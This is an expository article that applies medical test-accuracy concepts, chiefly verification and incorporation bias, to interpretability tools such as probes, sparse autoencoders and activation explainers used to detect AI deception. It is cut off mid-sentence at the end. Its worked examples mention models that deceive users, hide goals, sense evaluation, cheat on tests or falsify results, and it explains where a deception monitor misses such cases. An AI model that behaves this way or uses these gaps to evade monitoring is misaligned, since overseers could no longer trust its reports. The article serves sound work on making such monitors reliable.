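# Verification bias and incorporation bias in judging interpretability findings

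## How an interpretability tool is checked against the truth

Verification bias and incorporation bias are errors in measuring how accurate a test is. Medical researchers named them in studies that compare each patient's test result with the best available diagnosis. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models as well as what comes out of them, make the same kind of comparison. They build tools to detect things that a model's answers may hide, such as deception, a concealed goal or a suspicion that someone is testing the model. To check whether such a tool works, they need a separate way to find out whether the thing it is meant to detect is really there.

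### The tools

Before a language model produces any output, it computes long lists of numbers, layer after layer, for each word or part of a word it reads. These numbers, called activations, can hold information that never reaches the output, but people cannot read them without tools.

A probe is the simplest tool. Researchers collect texts, label each one (say, "deceptive" or "honest"), record the model's activations on them, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a probe can find only what someone has already defined and labelled. They add that a probe finds correlations, so it may detect information about deception that the model never uses.

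A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network, trained without labeled data, that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Each entry in the list is a feature. Training doesn't name the features, so a person or a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short label for it. Sharkey and colleagues argue that such a label is a hypothesis until it is tested, and criticize the field for often treating hypotheses as conclusions.

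In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs and observe how its behaviour changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes steering a model that was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". Adding a direction meant to replace the rabbit with a mouse worked about half the time. This is evidence that the direction affects the output, which a probe alone cannot provide because it only reads activations.

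Activation explainers are language models that put activations into words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models trained to answer free-form questions about another model's activations. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is a pair of models. One turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards a close match between the original and rebuilt activations. This reward does not require the explanation to be true, so a good reconstruction score is encouraging but does not measure how often the explanations are right.

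### Four counts

Suppose a company has an SAE feature labelled "deception". It runs transcripts of its model's work through the SAE and flags each one in which the feature's activation passes a set threshold. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of medical tests, calls the test under evaluation the index test, which here is this flagging tool. The target behaviour is what the tool should detect. The reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether the behaviour is present.

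The target behaviour needs a definition that does not depend on the feature's label. One such definition is that the model tells the user something that its own earlier work in the transcript contradicts. The reference standard could then be the answer that two reviewers agree on after reading the whole transcript. The definition matters because a "deception" feature might also be active when a user asks for a summary of a novel about a con man. Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish features that merely recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it, and warn that telling them apart may be hard. They still see a use for a tool that flags both, since it would catch the dangerous kind. Such a tool would also produce false alarms, which an evaluation has to count.

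Suppose 200 of 10,000 transcripts contain the behaviour. Each transcript falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the tool flags it and whether it contains the behaviour.

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the transcript | 120 | 490 | 610 |
| Tool does not flag it | 80 | 9,310 | 9,390 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Three measures come out of the table:

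- Sensitivity is the share of transcripts with the behaviour that the tool flags: 120/200, or 60%.
- Specificity is the share of transcripts without the behaviour that the tool leaves unflagged: 9,310/9,800, or 95%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged transcripts that really have the behaviour: 120/610, or about 20%.

About four in five of the tool's flags are wrong, despite its 95% specificity, because honest transcripts outnumber deceptive ones by 49 to 1. A 5% error rate on the honest transcripts yields 490 false alarms, compared with 120 correct flags. If the researchers had tested the same tool on 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 honest transcripts, it would have flagged 600 and 50, giving a misleading positive predictive value of 92%. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) gives a medical example of this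 mistake. A study of spinal abscess matched every patient with the disease to two controls, emergency patients who had spine pain but no abscess, and reported a predictive value of 83% for a set of three symptoms. That figure would hold in practice only if a third of similar patients had an abscess.

Overall accuracy is no better a guide, because a tool that never flagged anything would get 98% of transcripts right, more than the imagined tool's 94.3%.

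Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to confuse because they share a numerator, 120. But we can calculate predictive value from the 610 flagged transcripts alone, while for sensitivity we must also count the 80 that the tool missed, which are among the 9,390 unflagged transcripts that nobody had a reason to open. In *Less is Enough* (2026), a language model selected SAE features as relevant to tasks such as detecting toxic text, and human annotators confirmed 84% to 86% of a sample of its selections. This is a respectable predictive value, but it doesn't measure how many relevant features the language model missed.

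Bossuyt and colleagues stress that a tool's sensitivity and specificity vary with the mix of cases. If the 200 deceptive transcripts were all blatant lies, the feature would probably catch more than 60% of them, but that higher rate would not hold for subtler lies.

The column headings also overstate what any study can show. Researchers never see "behaviour present", only the reference standard's result. According to *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a medical study in this position can establish only how well a test agrees with the reference standard. The problem is particularly awkward in interpretability. If the reviewers work from the transcript, a deception that leaves no trace in the text goes into the "absent" column, and a tool that correctly detects it is recorded as giving a false alarm.

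### What counts as a case

Each case in the table above is a transcript, but a case could also be a single passage, a feature's label, or a whole model. Accuracy measured at one of these levels does not apply to another.

A feature that rarely gives false alarms on individual sentences can still give them often on whole transcripts. Suppose the deception feature is falsely set off by one honest sentence in a thousand, a specificity of 99.9%, and the company flags a 500-sentence transcript if any sentence sets off the feature. If the errors are independent, the chance that an honest transcript is not flagged is 0.999^500, so the specificity for transcripts is only about 61%.

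Researchers check feature labels by judging whether the description fits. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) inspected 200 randomly chosen features of an SAE for one of Google's Gemma models, along with their explanations on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features. For 155 of the 200, the texts that activated the feature most strongly showed no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, 23 had accurate explanations, so 11.5% of the features had both a clear pattern and a correct label. This makes it risky to pick a feature by its name, but the figure doesn't measure how well any one feature sorts transcripts, because a feature with a correct label can still miss most of the behaviour and one with a sloppy label may track it well.

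The published results on NLAs cover several levels at once:

- **Single claims.** An explanation can be plainly false. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows one that attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that such claims usually get the theme right even when the detail is wrong, so the same explanation can fail as a claim and pass as a theme.
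- **Transcripts.** Anthropic found signs that the model knew it was under evaluation on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and on less than 1% of real conversations with users. These are rates of flagging. They correspond to the 610 out of 10,000 in the table, and without a reference standard nobody can divide them into correct flags and false alarms.
- **Whole models.** Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motivation and set an AI auditor to uncover it. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one. Every attempt concerned a model that did have the motivation, so the result resembles a sensitivity. It gives no indication of how often the auditor would accuse an innocent model.

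None of these figures can substitute for another. *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), the current tool for judging bias in medical accuracy studies, has reviewers assess each estimate of accuracy separately, whereas the previous version had them assess each study as a whole. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, part of an online framework that borrows criteria from pharmacology and measurement theory, applies a similar test to interpretability by checking whether a number supports a claim at the level stated.

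### Two requirements on a fair comparison

The 60% and 95% figures are true of the imagined tool by definition. A real study will recover such figures only if it meets two requirements.

The choice of which cases to check must not distort the counts. Reviewers could read all 10,000 transcripts, but at fifteen minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of one person's work. They could also read a random sample of the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the unflagged ones, as long as they know what fraction of each they drew and scale the counts back up. When the US government's AI evaluators at CAISI searched for models cheating on tests, they judged it infeasible to review every transcript by hand and built a system of language-model reviewers to help. Partial verification bias arises when a case's chance of being checked depends on the tool's verdict and researchers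 leave the unchecked cases out of the calculation. In this example, reading only the 610 flagged transcripts to save time would introduce this bias and make a sensitivity of 60% appear to be 100%.

The check must also be independent of the tool. Reviewers should not see the feature's activation when they decide whether the model deceived the user, and their definition of deception should not mention the feature. Incorporation bias arises when the tool's output is all or part of the reference standard. Kohn and colleagues expect it to raise both sensitivity and specificity.

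A study can meet one requirement and fail the other. A team that read all 10,000 transcripts with the feature's activations highlighted would check every case, but its judgments would not be independent of the tool. A team that read only the 610 flagged transcripts, without knowing why it had received them, would judge them independently but could not know what the tool had missed.

This vocabulary comes from medical testing, and interpretability researchers do not appear to have adopted the names of the two biases. Applying them to probes and features is an analogy, but a close one, because the four cells and the arithmetic are the same. Interpretability does have similar proposals, such as the checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) for claims that a small set of components carries out a task. A language model would check whether the written explanation offers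 evidence on each point.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of clinical chatbots, applies the medical terms to a language model that judges the chatbots' answers. The judge is the index test, and the majority view of three physicians is the reference standard. The physicians saw the case and the answer but not the judge's label, which kept their assessments independent of it. To measure sensitivity, the researchers also assembled a set of answers rich in positive cases. They did this without looking at the judge's labels, so the labels could not affect which answers the physicians read. The same design would work for a probe, which reads activations rather than text.

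## How checking only flagged cases distorts accuracy

Doctors screen men for prostate cancer by measuring prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood. Only a biopsy can settle whether a man has cancer, and doctors usually recommend one only if his PSA is above a threshold such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. Cronin and Vickers (2008) point out in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* that this leaves little information about cancer in men below the threshold. If researchers calculate the test's accuracy from the biopsied men alone, they will count very few of the cancers the test missed, because very few men below the threshold had biopsies.

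Ransohoff and Feinstein described this error in 1978 and called it work-up bias. Begg and Greenes named it verification bias in 1983 and proposed a correction that uses the few unflagged patients whom doctors checked to estimate the results for the rest.

The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, a large American trial, later showed how many cancers the usual practice leaves out. It recommended a biopsy to every man who had not been diagnosed with prostate cancer after seven years, whatever his PSA. Coltman, Crawford and colleagues (2004), in *Prevalence of prostate cancer among men with a prostate-specific antigen level ≤4.0 ng per milliliter*, looked at 2,950 men in the trial who had never had a PSA above 4.0 or an abnormal rectal examination. The biopsies found cancer in 449 of them (15.2%), and in 6.6% of those with a PSA of 0.5 or less. In ordinary practice nobody would have biopsied these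 men, so their cancers would not have counted against the test.

*Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* (Ankerst, Chi and colleagues, 2005) reports a sensitivity of 20.5% and a specificity of 93.8% at a threshold of 4.1 in the same trial. These figures are also imperfect, because only 65% of the men had a biopsy and the trial admitted only men whose PSA was 3.0 or less at the start, which probably excluded many of the cancers that the test catches most easily. But the sensitivity is still far below the 100% that researchers would get by biopsying only the men above the threshold.

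Doctors often have good reasons not to check every patient. de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, mention a risky X-ray procedure for finding clots in the lungs, which doctors now consider unethical for low-risk patients. They also describe scans for the spread of cancer, where a surgeon can sample a bright spot but has no particular place to sample if the scan shows nothing. An AI company that reads only flagged transcripts has less justification, since reading an unflagged one takes time but harms nobody.

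### Calculating the error

We can calculate the size of the error using the imagined "deception" feature, which flags 610 of 10,000 transcripts. Let Se and Sp be its true sensitivity and specificity. Suppose reviewers verify a random share *a* of the flagged transcripts and a random share *b* of the unflagged ones, and calculate accuracy from the verified transcripts alone.

Of the transcripts that contain the behaviour, the tool flags a share Se, and reviewers read a share *a* of those. The tool misses the remaining 1 − Se, and reviewers read a share *b* of those. The sensitivity they calculate is the flagged portion of the deceptive transcripts they read:

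apparent sensitivity = Se·a / (Se·a + (1 − Se)·b)

For transcripts without the behaviour, the correct verdict is no flag, so *a* and *b* change places:

apparent specificity = Sp·b / (Sp·b + (1 − Sp)·a)

If *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel out, and both results are correct apart from random error. Otherwise, the error depends on their ratio. For example, reading half of the flagged transcripts and a twentieth of the unflagged ones causes the same distortion as reading all of the flagged ones and a tenth of the rest.

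Suppose the reviewers read all 610 flagged transcripts and a random 939 of the 9,390 unflagged ones. On average, that sample will contain 8 of the 80 missed cases.

| Verified transcripts only | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the transcript | 120 | 490 | 610 |
| Tool does not flag it | 8 | 931 | 939 |
| Total | 128 | 1,421 | 1,549 |

Apparent sensitivity is 120/128 (94%), but true sensitivity is 60%. Apparent specificity is 931/1,421 (66%), but true specificity is 95%. The tool therefore appears to miss very few cases and often flag honest transcripts, when it actually misses many cases and rarely flags honest transcripts.

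Cronin and Vickers get the same reversal in an invented example of 500 patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and find 50 cancers. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find 5. Among the biopsied patients, sensitivity is 91% and specificity is 58%. If the biopsied patients are typical of others with the same scan result, the correct figures for all 500 are 57% and 91%.

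The arithmetic is easier to follow in odds. The deception feature catches 120 cases and misses 80, so the odds of a catch are 1.5 to 1. Selective checking multiplies these odds by *a*/*b*, here 10, giving 15 to 1, or an apparent sensitivity of 94%. For honest transcripts, the odds of a correct verdict are 19 to 1. Selective checking divides these by 10, giving 1.9 to 1, or an apparent specificity of 66%.

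The next table shows how the error grows as reviewers read fewer unflagged transcripts. In every row, they read all the flagged transcripts, and the numbers are averages over many random samples.

| Unflagged transcripts read | Missed cases found | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,390 (all) | 80 | 60% | 95% |
| 4,695 (half) | 40 | 75% | 90% |
| 939 (a tenth) | 8 | 94% | 66% |
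| 94 (a hundredth) | about 1 | 99% | 16% |
| None | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The last row would be the same for any tool with at least one correct flag and one false alarm. When *b* is zero, no missed case enters the calculation, so sensitivity must be 100%. The only honest transcripts reviewers read are false alarms, so specificity must be 0%. A tool that flagged 610 transcripts at random would catch about 12 of the 200 deceptive ones and get the same two scores. Most readers would see that something was wrong with a specificity of 0%, but they might take a sensitivity of 100% reported by itself as a very good result.

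### What the flagged cases can still show

Selective checking does not distort every measure. The positive predictive value is 120/610, or about 20%, in both the full population and the verified sample. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged cases that lack the behaviour, is 99.1% in both. Each measure uses only flagged cases or only unflagged ones, and a random sample of either group is representative of that group.

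This holds only if nothing but the tool's verdict influences which cases reviewers check. De Groot and colleagues warn that predictive values also become biased when other information about the patients affects the choice. Suppose the reviewers read only the 150 flagged transcripts in which the user complained, and 75 of those are deceptive. They would calculate a positive predictive value of 50%, although only 20% of all the flags are correct.

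The diagnostic odds ratio also stays the same. It is the odds that the tool flags a case with the behaviour, divided by the odds that it flags a case without it. In the full population that is (120/80) / (490/9,310), or 28.5. In the verified sample it is (120/8) / (490/931), also 28.5. Selective checking multiplies both odds by *a*/*b*, so the factor cancels.

If reviewers read no unflagged transcripts, they can't calculate the diagnostic odds ratio or the negative predictive value. They have only the positive predictive value and the number of unread transcripts, which can support a claim about false alarms but not one about misses. Suppose the company is confident, from other evidence, that no more than 10% of its transcripts are deceptive. Then at least 9,000 are honest, and 490 false alarms among them mean a specificity of at least 94.6%. But the number of deceptive transcripts could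 be anything from 120 to 1,000, so sensitivity could be anything from 12% to 100%. Without the outside evidence, sensitivity could be as low as 1.3%.

Judging tools only by the cases they flag also favors tools that flag fewer cases. If the company raised the threshold until the feature flagged only 50 transcripts, 40 of them correctly, the positive predictive value would rise from 20% to 80%. But the feature would miss 160 of the 200 deceptive transcripts, up from 80, and the reviewers would not know because they check only flagged transcripts.

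### When unflagged cases get a cheaper check

Researchers who can't give everyone the best check often give the unflagged cases a less thorough one. In *Verification bias*, O'Sullivan, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) describe a study of the D-dimer test, a blood test that helps doctors look for deep vein thrombosis, a clot that usually forms in the leg. Patients with a positive result had an ultrasound scan, while those with a negative result had three months of routine follow-up. If a patient with a negative result had a clot whose symptoms went away on their own, the follow-up might miss it, and the study would count the negative result as correct. O'Sullivan and colleagues warn that this design may overestimate the test's sensitivity.

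The error here is differential verification bias, in which every patient is checked, but the kind of check depends on the result of the test being evaluated.

Suppose the company's reviewers read all 610 flagged transcripts in full and run a keyword search on the 9,390 unflagged ones. The search finds 20 of the 80 missed cases and raises no false alarms. The reviewers count the other 60 as honest, so apparent sensitivity is 120/140, or 86%. Specificity stays at 95%.

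This would be harder to detect than partial verification bias. Selective checking lowers apparent specificity as it raises apparent sensitivity, and the drop may make a reader suspicious. With the keyword search, specificity looks normal and every transcript has a result. The keyword search also distorts two measures that selective checking does not. The negative predictive value rises from 99.1% to 99.8%, and the diagnostic odds ratio rises from 28.5 to about 115.

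A team that reads only the flagged transcripts and records all the others as honest is doing an extreme version of the same thing, replacing the keyword search with an assumption. It would report a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%, which would make the tool look excellent.

A poor second check can also make a tool look worse than it is. If the keyword search wrongly reported deception in 1% of the honest unflagged transcripts, it would add 93 false misses to the 20 real ones, and the tool's sensitivity would appear to be 52%. O'Sullivan and colleagues say that the direction of the error depends on the relative accuracy of the two reference standards.

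The two checks may detect different things. De Groot and colleagues explain that in studies of appendicitis, a laboratory can examine the removed appendix for inflamed cells, or doctors can wait to see whether the patient recovers without surgery. Some patients with inflamed cells will recover, so they have appendicitis by the first standard but not the second. De Groot and colleagues advise reporting accuracy separately for each reference standard. A full reading and a keyword search differ in a similar way, because a model can mislead someone without using any of the listed words.

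Two medical studies show how much the second check can matter. In the first, doctors tested whether patients with an injured elbow could straighten their arm, hoping to rule out fractures without an X-ray. They planned to X-ray patients who could not straighten it and to telephone the others after 7 to 10 days, but 181 of the patients who could straighten their arm had an X-ray anyway. De Groot and colleagues used these 181 to recalculate the results, assuming they were typical of the rest. Judged by X-rays alone, the negative predictive value was lower than the original study had reported and fell below the desired 97%.

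The second study tested a lung scan for detecting clots. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, report that of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the definitive X-ray procedure. Doctors followed the other 74 for a year and saw no sign of clots. The negative predictive value was 91% without those 74 patients and 96% with them. The original investigators thought the true value lay between the two figures, probably closer to 96%.

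### How large the effects are in medical studies

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) measured the effects of design flaws across 487 studies of medical tests by comparing the diagnostic odds ratios of studies with and without each flaw. Pavlou and colleagues set the results beside those of an earlier review of 184 studies by Lijmer and colleagues. A ratio of 1 between studies with and without a flaw means the flaw made no difference on average, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

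| Flaw | Rutjes and colleagues | Lijmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Differential verification | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) |
| Partial verification | 1.1 (0.7–1.7) | 1.0 (0.8–1.3) |

Studies with differential verification reported diagnostic odds ratios 60% higher in one review and 120% higher in the other. The 60% figure is not statistically significant, since its confidence interval includes a ratio of 1, meaning no difference. Rutjes and colleagues attribute their wider intervals to a statistical model that allowed a flaw's effect to vary from one medical question to another. The effect of differential verification varied considerably, so neither average predicts the error in a particular study.

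The seemingly reassuring results for partial verification are based on the diagnostic odds ratio, which cannot detect the simplest form of this error. As the transcript example showed, the ratio doesn't change when only the tool's verdict determines which cases get checked. Both Rutjes and colleagues and Pavlou and colleagues acknowledge that opposite changes in sensitivity and specificity may have hidden an effect. Rutjes and colleagues also had only 34 studies with partial verification.

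Verification bias can change sensitivity and specificity much more than it changes the diagnostic odds ratio. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite a comparison of studies of the faecal occult blood test, which screens for bowel cancer by looking for traces of blood in stool. Studies with verification bias found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 88%, compared with 36% and 96% in studies without it. Sensitivity was nearly twice as high in the biased studies, but these figures imply a diagnostic odds ratio only about a quarter higher, 17 compared with 13.5. By the formulas above, shifts of this size would occur if patients with positive tests were three or four times as likely to get the definitive examination as those with negative tests. The two sets of studies may also have differed in other ways, so verification bias may not explain the whole gap.

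A ratio of about that size is realistic. In *Diagnostic Indications and Endoscopic Correlates of Fecal Occult Blood Testing in Hospitalized Patients*, 71% of patients with a positive test then had an endoscopy, compared with 29% of those with a negative test. If reviewers verified transcripts at those rates, the deception feature would appear to have a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 89%.

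The error can be much larger. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of a heart scan in which sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 13% among patients who went on to have the definitive test. After the Begg–Greenes correction, sensitivity was 65% and specificity was 67%. Cronin and Vickers report that only 1,853 of the 14,273 patients (13%) had received the definitive test.

The distortion is smaller in some studies. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure in breast cancer diagnosis* reports that correction lowered sensitivity from 97% to 86%, while specificity stayed above 99%. The test gave almost no false alarms, so checking its positive results more often than its negative ones could barely change specificity. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation in diagnostic test accuracy studies* (2013) found consistent evidence that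 both partial and differential verification affect results, and that the sources of bias it examined generally affected sensitivity more than specificity.

Medical researchers have often made these errors without noticing. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* describes a review by Greenes and Begg of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, which found that 26% had verification bias their authors had not recognised. A later review of 112 studies in major medical journals found verification bias in 54%. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling for binary diagnostic tests* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) still describes partial verification bias as frequent, more than forty years after Begg and Greenes published their correction.

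## Feature labels judged on the texts that activate the feature

An SAE can have a million features or more, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers have language models write the labels. The model writing a label receives only texts that activate the feature. Its label can describe those texts perfectly even if the feature is inactive on half of all the texts that fit the description.

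### How automated labelling works

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe an open-source version of the process. They ran 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) through a model and its SAE and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they showed a language model 40 short passages with the activating words marked and asked it to describe the pattern briefly. They then gave this description, the feature's label, to a language model and asked it to predict which passages in a new set would activate the feature. More accurate predictions gave the label a higher score.

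The labelling step uses only flagged texts. If a feature is active on geometry and arithmetic but never on algebra, all 40 passages will be about maths, and "maths" will seem the obvious label. The scoring step could reveal the mistake only if the new passages include algebra. Whether they do depends on the type of score.

| Score | What a language model does with the label | Inactive texts |
|---|---|---|
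| Simulation | Predicts how active the feature will be on each token | None, or a few random ones |
| Detection | Picks out the passages that will activate the feature | Random |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked words in a passage fit the label | Random, with some words marked anyway |
| Clarity | Writes new passages from the label, which researchers then run through the SAE | Random, for comparison |

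Simulation is the oldest of these, and Paulo and colleagues note that researchers traditionally ran it only on activating texts. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a version that adds five random fragments to five strongly activating ones. But the feature's activation must vary within each random fragment, which excludes fragments where the feature is never active.

Detection also uses inactive texts, but randomly chosen ones rarely contain the concept. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features are active on less than 0.1% of the data. Suppose a feature is active on 0.1% of passages, always correctly, while its concept appears in 0.2%. Its sensitivity is 50%, and about one in a thousand inactive passages is a miss. A sample of 100 inactive passages would contain no misses about 90% of the time, so the label would usually score as well as if the feature had missed nothing.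 If researchers verified 100 active and 100 inactive passages out of a million and calculated sensitivity from those alone, they would get about 99.9% on average, by the formula in the previous section.

The choice of flagged texts also affects the label and its measured accuracy. Paulo and colleagues labelled one feature using only the passages that activated it most strongly, and the label described buffers that separate or protect things. A second label, based on passages with a range of activation strengths, also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. Detection accuracy was 74% for the first label and 93% for the second. They warn that scoring labels only on the strongest examples would hide such differences. But a wider range of examples doesn't always help. For a feature related to food, it produced a vague label about prepositions and articles, and accuracy fell from 89%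 to 54%.

Some researchers use harder inactive texts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores labels on random inactive texts and, separately, on inactive texts that activate a similar feature. For the maths feature, those might well include algebra. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests the scoring methods. One test checks whether a method prefers a correct description to one that is twice as broad, and another checks whether it prefers a correct description to one that is too narrow. Most methods failed at least one. A method that fails the first test also cannot detect a feature that stays inactive on half the texts its label describes.

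### Why cost is not the obstacle

Doctors don't biopsy every man with a low PSA, because a biopsy can cause harm and is expensive. Checking a text that doesn't activate a feature harms nobody and costs very little. By Paulo and colleagues' estimates, detection scoring with an open model costs $588 for 100,000 features at 100 passages each, or about six-thousandths of a cent per passage. If a concept appears in one passage in 500, a language model would have to read about 50,000 random passages to find 100 examples, which would cost roughly $3. Doing this for a million features would cost about $3 million, which is impractical for a whole SAE, but a company that relied on a single "deception" feature could easily afford to check it.

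The arithmetic is therefore the same as in medicine, but here the checks are missing because of how the scores are designed. Automated labelling aims to describe what activates a feature, and a high score is reasonable evidence that a label does so. It is a mistake to treat the same score as evidence that the feature detects everything the label describes.

### Measuring how often a feature misses similar texts

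Huang, Geiger and colleagues looked for misses directly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). GPT-4 had written labels for neurons (the individual units of a network) in the older model GPT-2 XL, and they tested whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fit its label and on no others. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates. The clarity score in *FADE* (2025) also starts from the label, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses it to check whether texts generated from a label activate the feature more than random texts do.

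When a feature fails a test of this kind, the label may be too broad or the feature may be unreliable, and the result doesn't show which. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this problem by leaving out the label. They collected 15 passages that activated a feature, including the ten strongest examples, and asked a language model to write ten new passages with the same traits. They then ran the new passages through the original model and its SAE, and defined the feature's sensitivity as the share that activated it. In early trials, adding a label to the instructions made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many labels were too general.

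Tian and colleagues applied this method to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's small Gemma 2 2B model. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the similar passages, and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer. Eight were active on none, although for three of these the cause may be the new passages, which began with the words meant to activate the feature and so gave those words no preceding context. The other 94% of features were active on more than half of the passages. But label scores correlated only weakly with feature sensitivity (0.24), so they are a poor way to find the features that often fail to activate on similar passages.

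Ten passages per feature is a small sample. A feature that is active on 70% of similar passages would score 50% or less about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 probably have a higher true sensitivity than their scores. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 23 worst features, since a feature with a true sensitivity of 50% would score 20% or less only about 5% of the time.

The results also depend on whether the new passages resemble the old ones. Tian and colleagues had human annotators, who did not know where each passage came from, compare 102 passages with real activating examples. The set contained 62 new passages that had failed to activate the feature, 24 real activating passages, and 16 passages from other features. The annotators rated 79% of the new passages indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the real activating passages. They rated only one of the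 62 new passages unrelated, and they rated all 16 passages from other features unrelated or weakly related. This is good evidence that most of the new passages did resemble the real examples and that the feature missed them.

However, the 6% figure covers only the 2,061 features that Tian and colleagues kept from an initial 10,000. They dropped features with fewer than 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens and features that often became inactive when the passages were shortened. The second rule prevents them from mistaking an effect of shortening for a miss, but it may also remove unreliable features. Across 112 smaller SAEs, it excluded 36% of features on average and raised average sensitivity from 83% to 98%. The 7,939 features left out of the main analysis may therefore miss far more than the ones they kept.

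Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs. It fell from 92% to 94% in SAEs with 65,000 features to 85% to 87% in those with a million, so the share of missed passages roughly doubled. Tian and colleagues found this decline in seven types of SAE, and it persisted after they adjusted for how often features were active. Researchers build larger SAEs to get more specific features, so the features they most want may be less reliable.

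Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found that the sensitivity problem is worst among less common features. They measured sensitivity by paraphrasing texts and checking whether features stayed active, using SAEs that keep only the *k* highest-scoring features for each token. Raising *k* from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rarer features (those active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens) from 64.5% to 49.7%, while the size of the SAE made little difference. These features often score barely high enough to be kept, so a small change in wording can make them inactive. Even so, they were active far more often than the features Tian and colleagues dropped for rarity.

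Tian and colleagues found that letting more features be active at once generally increased sensitivity, whereas Huang and colleagues found that it reduced the sensitivity of rarer features. The two studies used different SAEs and different tests, and neither settles the question. Huang and colleagues also caution that some features may detect particular wording, in which case it is correct for them to become inactive on a paraphrase.

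Feature sensitivity is also limited because the texts that activate the feature define what counts as similar. Tian and colleagues instruct the language model not to introduce kinds of variation that the examples lack. If a maths feature is never active on algebra, its examples will contain no algebra, and the new passages probably won't either. The feature could have a sensitivity of 100% by this measure and still miss every algebra text.

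### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) explains why SAEs learn features with gaps like this. Training rewards an SAE for rebuilding activations accurately while keeping few features active. Suppose an SAE has one feature for maths and another for algebra. Every algebra text is also a maths text, so it should activate both. But the SAE can build the information about maths into the algebra feature and leave the maths feature inactive on algebra texts. It then rebuilds the activation equally well with one active feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

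Chanin and colleagues demonstrated absorption with artificial data containing four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, more general feature, the SAE's feature for the general one became inactive whenever the specific one was present. They also proved that absorption improves the SAE's training score in this situation.

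To look for absorption in real models, the researchers chose an easily checked concept, the first letter of a word. One feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B appeared to detect words starting with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead. Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on whether the model named S as the first letter. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the part of the feature that represented "starts with S", so the model still represented the first letter, but through the "short" feature.

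Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Rates were higher in larger SAEs and in those with fewer active features. Their estimates are probably too low, because they count a case only when one feature clearly takes over and the main features are completely inactive. SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests, includes a similar measure. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates this measure with a feature that is active on seven out of ten words starting with S, a sensitivity of 70%. The absorption score measures how often other features cover the cases the main one misses.

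Absorption makes a feature's misses systematic. A "deception" feature might be inactive whenever a model falsifies test results, because a narrower feature covers those cases. Monitoring the narrower feature as well would catch them, but researchers would first have to know that this feature existed.

### Labels that fit only one collection of texts

A label can also be wrong about the texts that activate a feature if they come from a different source than the texts used to write the label. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this in the neurons of BERT, an early Google language model. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events on particular dates. In novels, they were about characters handling documents, business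 cards or walkie-talkies.

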